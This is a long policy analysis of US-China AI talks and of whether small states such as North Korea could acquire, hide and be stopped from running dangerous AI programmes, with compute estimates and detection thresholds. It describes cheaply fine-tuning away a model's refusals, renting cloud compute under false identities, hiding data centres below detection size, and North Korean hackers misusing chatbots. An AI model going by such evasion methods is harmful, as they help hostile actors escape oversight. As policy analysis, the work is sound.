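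Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy among the fields for more cooperation. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call constructive strategic stability.

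The next day Bessent was more specific, saying that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Xinhua's account mentions human control only in general terms.

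Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not defined a major operation or said how much a human must do. Even an officer who approves a machine's target list in three seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on such recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people. Inspectors would have great difficulty checking human involvement from outside, and neither army is likely to let them watch.

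It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue due by November. udn reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but only briefly and without settling any details.

### What Washington wants

Bessent wants each side to know more about what the other is doing. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

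The Trump administration does not want limits on American AI development. At the APEC summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. On the same day, he told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits. Asked what these limits were, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

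The United States is also tightening its chip controls while it talks with China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved against Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres abroad, a gap in the controls that Anthropic had complained about. Bessent said afterwards that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this competition and the promise on military AI.

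Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, but Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. By Daley's reasoning, the same confidence makes it harder to reach a deal that requires the leading country to reveal its projects.

### What Beijing wants

In Washington, Xi said the two countries should each develop their own strengths without guarding against each other, and called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI (李 and 颜, Xinhua, 2026, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*). The first point is a polite objection to export controls. The commerce ministry's spokesperson was blunter on 1 December, saying the new American rules on chips and remote computing were meant to suppress China's AI (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*).

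More detail comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people close to the Chinese negotiators say that there was little time in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. The article sees three possible subjects:

- The two governments could agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major one and when a model is seriously out of control.
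- They could settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report.
- They could place the talks in a broader framework, with a full part for China and a voice for more countries.

The first two subjects are practical and close to what Western analysts are asking for. An obligation to report incidents, with consequences for failing to do so, would go further than anything Washington has described. It would also be hard to enforce, since a government could easily claim it had not known about an escaped model.

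Some researchers in China would go further. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists signed a joint statement on red lines for AI at a Beijing meeting organised by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The signatories wanted no system to copy or improve itself without human approval, and none to give substantial help in making weapons of mass destruction. They recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War to avoid nuclear catastrophe. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri, an Israeli legal scholar who teaches at Peking University's law school in Shenzhen, proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

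These views show that some people in China are concerned about severe risks, but they are weak evidence of what Xi would sign. Lonergan notes that Chinese leaders see AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. They could therefore be strict about uncontrolled systems at home and still be unwilling to admit foreign inspectors. China did acknowledge in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

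The third subject in Yuyuan Tantian's list conflicts with the idea that two powers should decide for everyone. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

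Sebastian Mallaby's bargain would require China to stop publishing its most powerful models and to help keep them from smaller states. That would break with an offer Xi has made to much of the developing world. China could still promote weaker open models and agree to hold back any that would help someone make a biological weapon. The Beijing red lines suggest that Chinese scientists would support this, and Xi's language about preventing misuse is compatible with it. But the two governments would need to share test results on their best models, which would raise the problem of inspections and secrets again.

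Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so a breakdown over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt it too.

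## Whether a small state would want a dangerous AI programme and could build one

Smaller states take no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Their absence matters much only if some of them want dangerous AI and could get it. North Korea is the obvious first case, because it has already built nuclear weapons despite international prohibitions and several researchers have followed its work on AI. But it is poor and under heavy sanctions, so it is a better guide to what a hostile small state might want than to what a rich one could build.

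### What AI would add to a nuclear deterrent

An unused nuclear weapon still deters, because enemies know it exists. AI is a weaker deterrent. A government can't display a hacking tool in public as it can a missile, and victims can fix the vulnerability once they work out how the hackers got in. North Korea, with about 60 warheads, therefore has little reason to want AI as a second deterrent. Its other reasons for wanting AI differ between the three levels of capability.

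Military AI suits a poor army that expects to fight richer ones. A drone that finds its own target can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link, and it costs far less than a crewed aircraft. In 2025 Kim Jong Un inspected new attack drones and called putting AI into drones a "top-priority task", according to RUSI, a British defence think tank.

The same technology helps a ruler watch his own people. *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), from the Washington research project 38 North, predicts that domestic surveillance will remain a priority and says face recognition and tracking could strengthen it. A dictator who fears a coup more than an invasion may value surveillance above any weapon. The Human Rights Foundation reports that Cambodia's police are also linking 487 cameras to an AI system, with Chinese support.

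For models that can be misused, the clearest motive is money. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries that tracks North Korea's breaches of UN sanctions, says North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The US State Department later put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). North Korea has faced more sanctions for these thefts but no air strikes, so a model that made its hackers more productive would be very attractive.

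The motive for biological weapons is weaker. A disease could spread back to the country that released it, and an attack traced to North Korea might start the war its nuclear weapons are meant to prevent. A government with its own laboratories also needs an AI model's help less than amateurs do. A hostile state without nuclear weapons might see a pathogen as a cheap deterrent, but to deter anyone it would have to reveal a weapon that nearly every country has promised not to have.

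Superintelligence is the hardest programme for a small state to justify. The state would start far behind, and if the first superintelligence gives its owner lasting dominance, coming second is worth nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler thinks he has one chance in a thousand of building it first, and a 5 per cent chance that a great power will find the project and destroy his regime. Superintelligence would have to be worth more than 50 times as much to him as his regime before the attempt made sense. He might also lose control of the system, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that danger to deter any ruler who understands it.

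That calculation changes for a ruler who expects to fall anyway, for instance because he thinks the United States will use a superintelligence against him. Progress by the leading powers could therefore create demand for a side programme, just as the end of Soviet protection increased North Korea's interest in the bomb.

Scott Sagan's other two motives for nuclear weapons, domestic lobbies and national prestige, apply to AI as well. North Korea amended its constitution in 2019 to make the spread of information technology an economic goal, and its state media said that data is worth more than gold and crude oil in the age of AI. Most small states want AI for ordinary reasons such as growth and independence. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that open-weight models are one of the few ways for poorer countries to have their own AI without sending their data to foreign companies.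 Demand from these countries gives developers a good reason to keep publishing models that a hostile state can also download.

### What North Korea is doing with AI

North Korea has worked on AI since the 1990s and has had a state research institute for it since 2013. Hyuk Kim's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024) describes this work. In one project from 2022, a program learned by trial and error to fight a simulated battle, earning points for winning, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survived. Kim considers the simulation embryonic, but the research cites a study by Chinese researchers whose lead author has military ties. Most of the other research he found was civilian, such as forecasting droughts and arranging fuel safely in a reactor.

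North Korea has published little AI research. In *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024), Hyuk Kim searched a database of scientific papers for about 800 technical terms. He found 161 papers with North Korean authors from 2017 to 2023 that might involve AI, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide, which ranked the country 145th of 160. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, despite a 2016 UN resolution banning scientific cooperation with North Korea. The search did not cover North Korea's domestic journals or any secret work, so it understates the effort. But even ten times as many papers would be less than 0.1 per cent of the world total.

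In late 2025, South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy described simple programs from North Korean research that recognise faces, follow several objects at once and imitate speech using little electricity and data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). A second report in June 2026 said the researchers use old Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips, according to NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*. HRF's account adds that most of this equipment dates from 2016 to 2018 or was smuggled in second-hand. The institute worked from university publications, which are weak evidence of how well a system performs outside the laboratory.

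Russia is supporting North Korean production of Shahed-type attack drones and has supplied electronic-warfare equipment, according to RUSI, which says Pyongyang is now pursuing AI-assisted targeting. 38 North thinks some of the AI work on drones is still at an early stage. Russia's involvement weakens the idea that Washington and Beijing can settle matters between them, because their agreement would not bind Russia, which is doing the most to improve North Korea's drones.

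North Korea's best-documented use of AI is in hacking and fraud, and it relies on other countries' models. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that hackers used chatbots to write more convincing emails to victims and to help with malicious code. Two of the main groups obtained ChatGPT accounts, and one also obtained accounts for the Chinese model DeepSeek in 2025. OpenAI reported some of this activity in February 2025. A month earlier, Google had found that North Korean hackers were using its Gemini chatbot to seek information on the South Korean military and to steal cryptocurrency, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*.

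Thousands of North Koreans also work remotely for foreign companies under false names. 38 North describes one who fed the subtitles of a video interview into a chatbot and read out its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him that same day, all for AI development jobs. Since the third quarter of 2025, such workers have used faked pictures and voices more often.

AI's contribution so far is easy to exaggerate. About $1.4 billion of the $1.65 billion that North Korea stole in the first nine months of 2025 came from a single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The hackers got in by deceiving a developer at one of Bybit's suppliers, and the monitoring team's account of the theft does not mention AI. North Korea was already very good at stealing this way, and for now chatbots mostly help its people write better English and work faster.

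An AI company can see what its customers ask and close their accounts, which gives hackers a reason to run models themselves. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that a North Korean group called Kimsuky had installed three programs for running open-weight models on its own server. Genians also found Korean tutorials and software for building AI agents. It found no sign that the group had trained a model, and judged that the group was still learning. This is one company's analysis of one server, but it is consistent with 38 North's view that North Korea prefers adapting other people's technology to developing its own.

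North Korea mined its own uranium and ran its own reactor for its nuclear programme, but there is no public evidence that it has made a comparable effort to train a frontier AI model. Whether it could train one depends largely on how much compute that would take.

### A threshold that keeps falling

The IAEA sets a significant quantity of plutonium at a fixed 8 kg, but Kamel (2024) writes in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target". If the amount of plutonium needed fell each year to a third of the previous year's, 8 kg would shrink to about 100 grams in four years, close to the 90 grams that North Korea admitted to having in its first plutonium declaration to the IAEA.

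A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 25 times the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of the top speed of an H100 in a common 16-bit format, the run would take one chip about 8,000 years. A developer could finish it in three months with 32,000 chips, which would cost about $1 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. MIRI's draft assumes a faster format, which would cut the number of chips and their total cost by about 60 per cent.

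If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the same capability needs 8,000 ÷ *g*ᵗ chip-years after *t* years. The result is very sensitive to *g*:

| Improvement per year | Chip-years after two years | Chip-years after four years | Chips for a three-month run after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 2,400 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 3 times | 880 | 98 | 390 |
| 6 times | 220 | 6 | 24 |

The first two rates come from a study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or nearly a threefold improvement a year. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, and the slow end gives the 1.8 in the table. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is closer to sixfold a year and also very uncertain. After four years, the compute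 requirements implied by the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of more than 100, so any particular date is too uncertain to plan around.

A small state would probably do worse than the table suggests. It would have to learn methods that the leading companies increasingly keep secret, some of which help most in very large runs. The table also includes only the compute for one successful run, but developers use a lot more beforehand on experiments and failures. Newer chips would help, since each does more computation in a year than an H100.

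North Korea could afford 32,000 H100 chips. The cryptocurrency it stole in 2025 was worth about twice their price, although it loses part of what it steals when converting it to cash and also spends money on missiles. It would have more difficulty buying that many chips, because sellers must refuse to supply it, and then powering them. The chips would need about 22 megawatts of steady power, before any cooling, and the country is short of electricity. If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, 390 would be enough after four years. A smuggler could deliver those in about 50 ordinary eight-chip servers.

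A rich state that Washington regards as a customer faces much lower barriers, because it could legally buy the 32,000 chips today. North Korea's poverty is therefore no reason for reassurance about small states in general. The important questions for a rich state are whether its suppliers attach conditions and what happens if it later breaks them.

The leading companies would keep advancing while a small state caught up. Suppose they quadruple their compute each year and triple what each unit of it can achieve. After four years they would have 256 times as much compute, and each unit would achieve 81 times as much, so their largest runs would be worth about 20,000 of today's. A small state that had only just caught up with today's models could not hope to dominate anyone with them. But if today's models could already help someone to make a pathogen, the small state's copy would be just as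 dangerous, whatever the leaders had built since.

### Getting a model without training one

The simplest way for a government to get an AI model is to download an open-weight one, which someone else has already paid to train. According to Gomes, only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the kind of chips AI needs. But by 2025 the website Hugging Face offered more than two million models to anyone with an internet connection, and free software can run smaller or compressed ones on a home computer.

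Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put their average lag at about three months. Most of the strongest open models come from China, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months over a longer period. In June 2026 HRF reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came extremely close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on complex programming tasks. Programming skill is useful to hackers, but it is an imperfect measure of how well a model could break into a defended network. Open models may also do better on public tests than in real work, so the true gap could be wider.

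In February 2025, Asia Business Daily's *"DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US," Says North Korea* quoted North Korean praise for DeepSeek as a cheap, open model that did not need the most advanced chips.

An open model's refusals will not stop a government that can remove them by fine-tuning. In an experiment that Gomes cites, removing a model's refusals cost less than 20 cents. The experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models are also vulnerable if their owners let customers retrain them.

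The second route is to rent compute. Sanctions and export controls deal mainly with physical goods, and Hyuk Kim warned in January 2024 that cloud services could let North Koreans use advanced chips they cannot import. He wanted cloud companies to screen new customers more carefully. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, the full 8,000 chip-years would cost about $210 million, and a provider would know a great deal about any customer that size. After four years of threefold improvement a year, the 98 chip-years needed would cost about $2.6 million. Some North Koreans can pass job interviews under false names, so they might well be able to open an account for that amount, or several smaller ones.

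A state that stole the weights of a closed frontier model would reach the frontier at once. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team thinks North Korea's cyber forces are approaching those of China and Russia in sophistication. According to 38 North, some of the remote workers have permission to steal their employers' technology, and North Korea may use it to advance its own AI. 38 North also mentions a new research centre under the military intelligence service, close to the universities that train hackers, but gives no example of North Koreans stealing a frontier model. A freelance programmer at a small AI company is far from having access to a leading company's weights. The Bybit theft is still a bad sign, because the hackers reached a well-funded target through a supplier.

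A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while its owner goes on improving the original. A thief would have to steal repeatedly to stay at the frontier, but one successful theft would be enough for someone who wanted a single dangerous capability.

### Whether having the model is enough

Supporters of chip controls reply that a model is useless without chips to run it. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would need 13 of them. That is more than most criminals own, but a government could easily get them, and MIRI's draft would not require the owner to register a cluster that small.

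Running many copies takes far more compute. A state that wanted to search all of its enemies' software for weaknesses, or to have AI systems do research on better AI, would need thousands of chips working continuously. The reply is therefore strong for ambitious programmes but weak for a biological weapon, because a scientist who wants advice might need only a few long conversations. The misuse that could kill the most people may be among those that need the least compute.

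The cost of running a model of a given quality also falls very quickly. Gomes cites the Stanford AI Index, which found that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He stresses that training has not become similarly cheap and remains concentrated in a few countries. That is an obstacle for a state that wants to build its own models, but it does little to stop one that is content to use other people's.

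Defenders also have better models than attackers, and more chips to run them on. If an open model trails the frontier by three to seven months, software companies have that long to find and repair the weaknesses it will be able to exploit. This works only if AI companies give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and if users install the repairs. North Korea's largest thefts have often started with a person opening a malicious file, which software repairs can't entirely prevent.

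A lead of a few months may be worth much less in biology. A better model might help design a vaccine, but factories still have to make it and clinics give it to people.

Gomes argues that restricting open models would push people towards foreign or illicit suppliers, and wants new chips with built-in checks on how their owners use them. This may be a better plan than a ban for ordinary users, but it would do little about North Korea for many years, because the country already uses older chips without such checks. Gomes lists old hardware as an unsolved problem.

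### Excluded, delayed or already supplied

Small states already have military AI. The software in a drone can run on chips like those in a phone. No government could keep such chips from North Korea, and Russia is willing to help with the rest. Controls on the best chips can delay only the systems that process enormous amounts of data, such as those Paul Bracken expects armies to use to track mobile missiles.

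Hackers working for small states already have models that help them, either through accounts with American and Chinese companies or on their own servers. These models are usually some months behind the best. There is a better chance of delaying small states' access to models that help with biological weapons, because developers can test a model before they publish it and withhold it if it gives serious help. That delay ends once any developer publishes such a model or has one stolen.

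A poor small state can't at present train its own superintelligence, assuming that one requires more compute than today's largest models. Efforts to deny it one would have to last, because the compute required would fall as efficiency improved. Suppose the first superintelligence took 10²⁸ FLOP, a number chosen only for illustration, or about 800,000 chip-years. The requirement would fall to around 100 chip-years in eight years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and in five years if it improved sixfold a year. The state could also acquire a superintelligence suddenly through theft.

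The leading countries supply most of what small states can use at the two more dangerous levels, including open models, chatbots and published research that makes training cheaper, so the inference from nuclear history holds better for AI than it did for plutonium. The superpowers could not take away North Korea's uranium by settling their own differences, but the United States and China could cut off much of the future supply of dangerous models by agreeing not to publish them and by guarding them properly. An agreement that capped only the size of their training runs would leave most of that supply in place.

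## Whether a hidden programme could be found and stopped, and how many failures are tolerable

Even if the United States and China guarded chips and models carefully, some would probably reach hostile small states. Other governments would then have to notice what those states were doing and be able to stop it.

### What an outsider could see

A government that trains its own AI models has to buy, house, power and cool chips, and hire people who can use them. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post that borrows anti-money-laundering methods, lists traces that these steps can leave, including shell companies, import records for servers, building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. Each can have an innocent explanation, so an analyst needs several that point to the same place.

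Investigators can trace even quite small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of nine H100s. But C4ADS published its findings in September 2026, long after the chips had arrived, and many other shipments leave no public trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, less than half of the middle estimate.

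Large buildings are easier to see. Epoch AI also maps big data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's reasons for judging that 110,000 chips at one site were running. The turbines looked connected, little construction was left around them, and Elon Musk had posted about the project. By November 2025 the map covered about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites, so the other 85 per cent doesn't show how much spies would miss. But this method would have less evidence to use in North Korea, which doesn't publish building permits or post about its data centres.

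*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests looking for hidden sites with satellite and infrared images and then sending inspectors. Network traffic probably reveals less, because chips in training exchange most of their data inside the data centre. Intelligence agencies are more likely to learn about a project by intercepting its staff's messages.

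Frontier research also depends on a small number of people. According to a guess in a MIRI post, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped work. Other governments would notice if some of them moved to North Korea. The treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also offer asylum to people who report secret projects, and to their families. But a state that only wants to run a stolen model needs competent engineers rather than top researchers, and North Korea already trains such engineers.

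### How large a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare how easily outsiders could find data centres of different sizes. They measure size in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing speed. The last column of the table adds how long each site would need for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, with the chips at 40 per cent of their top speed:

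| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could notice | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually heavy cooling for the size of the building | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling much like that of other commercial buildings | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing from outside | 80 years |

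Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners did not try to hide them. Such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but typically needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

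They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. If the figure is roughly right, a patient government could already complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a site that outsiders might miss.

This limit will also become less useful over time. If training became three times as efficient each year, the 32,000 H100s needed today to finish such a run in three months would fall below 10,000 after a little over a year and below 1,000 after a little over three. Chips are improving too. Scher and Thiergart say their performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, so in four years a 10-megawatt site with new chips could do the work of about 65,000 H100s.

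Small sites are also harder to find because there are so many buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A screening method that wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent data centres would raise about 16 false alarms among 800 large ones, but 400 among 20,000 of all sizes. The draft on the book's website limits inspectors to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

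Other published estimates concern the total number of hidden chips instead of the size of one site:

- Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unexplained, which is a rough upper limit on any hidden cluster.
- The MIRI post guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its proposed agreement. The number would fall as chips broke down.
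- A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate for China. In the year before a deal, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

The last estimate is the highest because it describes a great power with its own chip industry, in a scenario where the world has far more chips than it does now. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that even this project would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself. A small state could not hide that many chips, but 10,000, the low end of MIRI's guess, would be plenty for a state that wanted a dangerous model and did not need to overtake anyone.

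Some of these methods could not be used against North Korea. Aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, checking power records depends on power companies sharing them, and only treaty members must admit inspectors. Outsiders would have to rely on satellites, spies, hacking and trade records. But a steady load of 10 megawatts should stand out more in a country short of electricity than in Virginia.

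### How this compares with looking for a bomb programme

Not all nuclear plants are easy to detect either. A reactor gives off a lot of heat, and reprocessing its fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect in the air. A centrifuge plant is much harder to detect. One that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year might draw only about 100 kilowatts, roughly the same as 100 H100 AI chips. A frontier training run is therefore much easier to find from its electricity use alone than a small enrichment plant.

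Nuclear inspectors' main advantage over AI inspectors comes once they are inside a site. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory can find particles of enriched uranium on the cloths years after the work took place. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, much of it apparently from second-hand Pakistani equipment. A chip carries no such residue of its past calculations, so an inspector who reaches a data centre after a training run will have to rely on records that the owner could have altered.

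Inspectors can do better at sites they watch continuously. Baker and colleagues want to borrow the IAEA's tamper-evident cameras and its practice of checking a building against its design, which for AI would mean looking for hidden rooms full of chips. But these methods work only in countries that let inspectors in, and North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors in 2002.

### What it would take to stop a nuclear-armed state

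A great advantage of denying a state chips is that nobody has to confront it directly. But suppliers must keep up the effort for as long as the danger lasts, and a small programme could run on a tiny share of the chips now smuggled. At the same rate of improvement, 660 H100s, one-thousandth of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling into China, would be enough for the three-month run within four years.

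Sanctions work only if the target still has trade to cut off and governments are willing to enforce them. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and an 11-country team now monitors them outside the UN. North Korea also replaces some of the income lost to sanctions with stolen cryptocurrency. New sanctions might still deter a state with more trade to lose.

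China has much more leverage, since it accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade. In early 2003 it reportedly stopped oil deliveries for three days, and North Korea joined talks in Beijing that April. Stopping deliveries for months would risk North Korea's collapse, which China fears. Russia could now replace some of the supplies, so China might take that risk without getting the result it wanted.

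Cyber sabotage needs a way into the target. The United States reportedly tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme around 2010 but could not get it into the isolated computers it needed to reach. Hackers who use AI to steal are easier to get at because they have to connect to the internet. Saboteurs would also have to keep the damage from spreading to North Korea's nuclear command system.

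Force would require a government to accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. Suppose that an AI project, left alone, has a chance *p* of causing *D* deaths, and that an attack would remove a share *s* of this danger. The attack also has a chance *w* of starting a nuclear exchange that kills *N* people. Counting only deaths, the attack is worthwhile if

*s* × *p* × *D* > *w* × *N*

With invented values of 10 per cent for *w* and one million for *N*, the right-hand side is 100,000 deaths. For a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people, the left-hand side is at most 10,000, so the attack makes no sense. For a superintelligence with a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, the left-hand side is 80 million times *s*, so the attack would look worthwhile even if it removed about an eighth of one per cent of the danger.

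MIRI expects leaders who fear extinction to reason in roughly this way. In its post, MIRI imagines them threatening to destroy another country's AI infrastructure even if that country would see the attack as grounds for military retaliation, but it does not analyse the case of a nuclear-armed target. The calculation also depends on *p*, which nobody can measure, so a leader who thought an ordinary data centre had a small chance of ending the world could use it to justify starting a nuclear war over that data centre.

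### What nobody can undo once the weights have been copied

Libya shipped its centrifuges to the United States, and inspectors could compare South Africa's uranium with its production records. A government that gave up a stolen AI model could hand over a disk, but inspectors could not confirm that it had kept no copy.

This problem has already arisen on a small scale with nuclear weapons. In 2008 the Swiss government announced that it had destroyed nuclear weapon designs from the computers of a family that had worked with A. Q. Khan, but nobody could be sure that there were no other copies. A bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, however, whereas a copied AI model needs only chips, which are far easier to get.

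Each means of stopping a programme therefore achieves much less after a copy than before one:

| Means | While the state is still trying to get a model | After it has copied a finished one |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Can prevent or delay training | Limits how many copies it can run and how fast it can improve them |
| Sanctions | May persuade it to give up | May persuade it to promise not to use the model, which nobody can check |
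| Pressure from a patron | Can cut off money, power and equipment | Can punish use of the model, but can't recover it |
| Cyber sabotage | Can ruin a training run | Destroys only the copies it reaches |
| Force | Can destroy the data centre | Destroys chips, but backups may survive elsewhere |

In the formula above, *s* is close to zero for a model that runs on a few chips, because the state could keep a copy and soon start again. It is higher for a project that needs thousands of chips in one place.

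Daley writes that if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during the run, a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences that the parties have agreed in advance. A state outside the agreement would accept none of this, so the most important safeguard against such a state is the security of the companies whose models it might steal.

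Late information still has some value. A company that discovers a theft can tell software firms which weaknesses the stolen model is good at finding, and governments can tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. This is a good reason to make companies report thefts at once, even if the report is embarrassing.

### How many failures are tolerable

Nine states have nuclear weapons, yet many people call the nonproliferation regime a success because no one has used the weapons in war since 1945. They credit this largely to deterrence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) applies a much stricter standard to superintelligence, arguing that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds one with present methods. Deterrence would help little, since the builders would not intend the disaster.

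If governments stop each of *n* independent attempts with probability *q*, the chance that they stop all of them is *q*ⁿ:

| Chance of stopping each attempt | Chance of stopping all of 10 | Chance of stopping all of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

The nuclear record is close to the first row. More than thirty states have explored building the bomb. Five of them are the recognised nuclear powers. Of the other twenty-five or so, five built one and about 80 per cent did not. That figure overstates the regime's success, because many of those states gave up for their own reasons. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all of ten attempts, governments would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each one.

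Real attempts would not be independent, because a leaked model or a cheaper training method could help many states at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a leak, that it would let all ten states succeed, and that otherwise all ten fail. Each attempt still has a 90 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that all ten fail is now 90 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if the attempts were independent. If one superintelligence is as bad as ten, that is a great improvement. For hacking or biological weapons, where the harm adds up, the average number of successes is one in both cases, but with a leak the successes would come together and could overwhelm the defenders.

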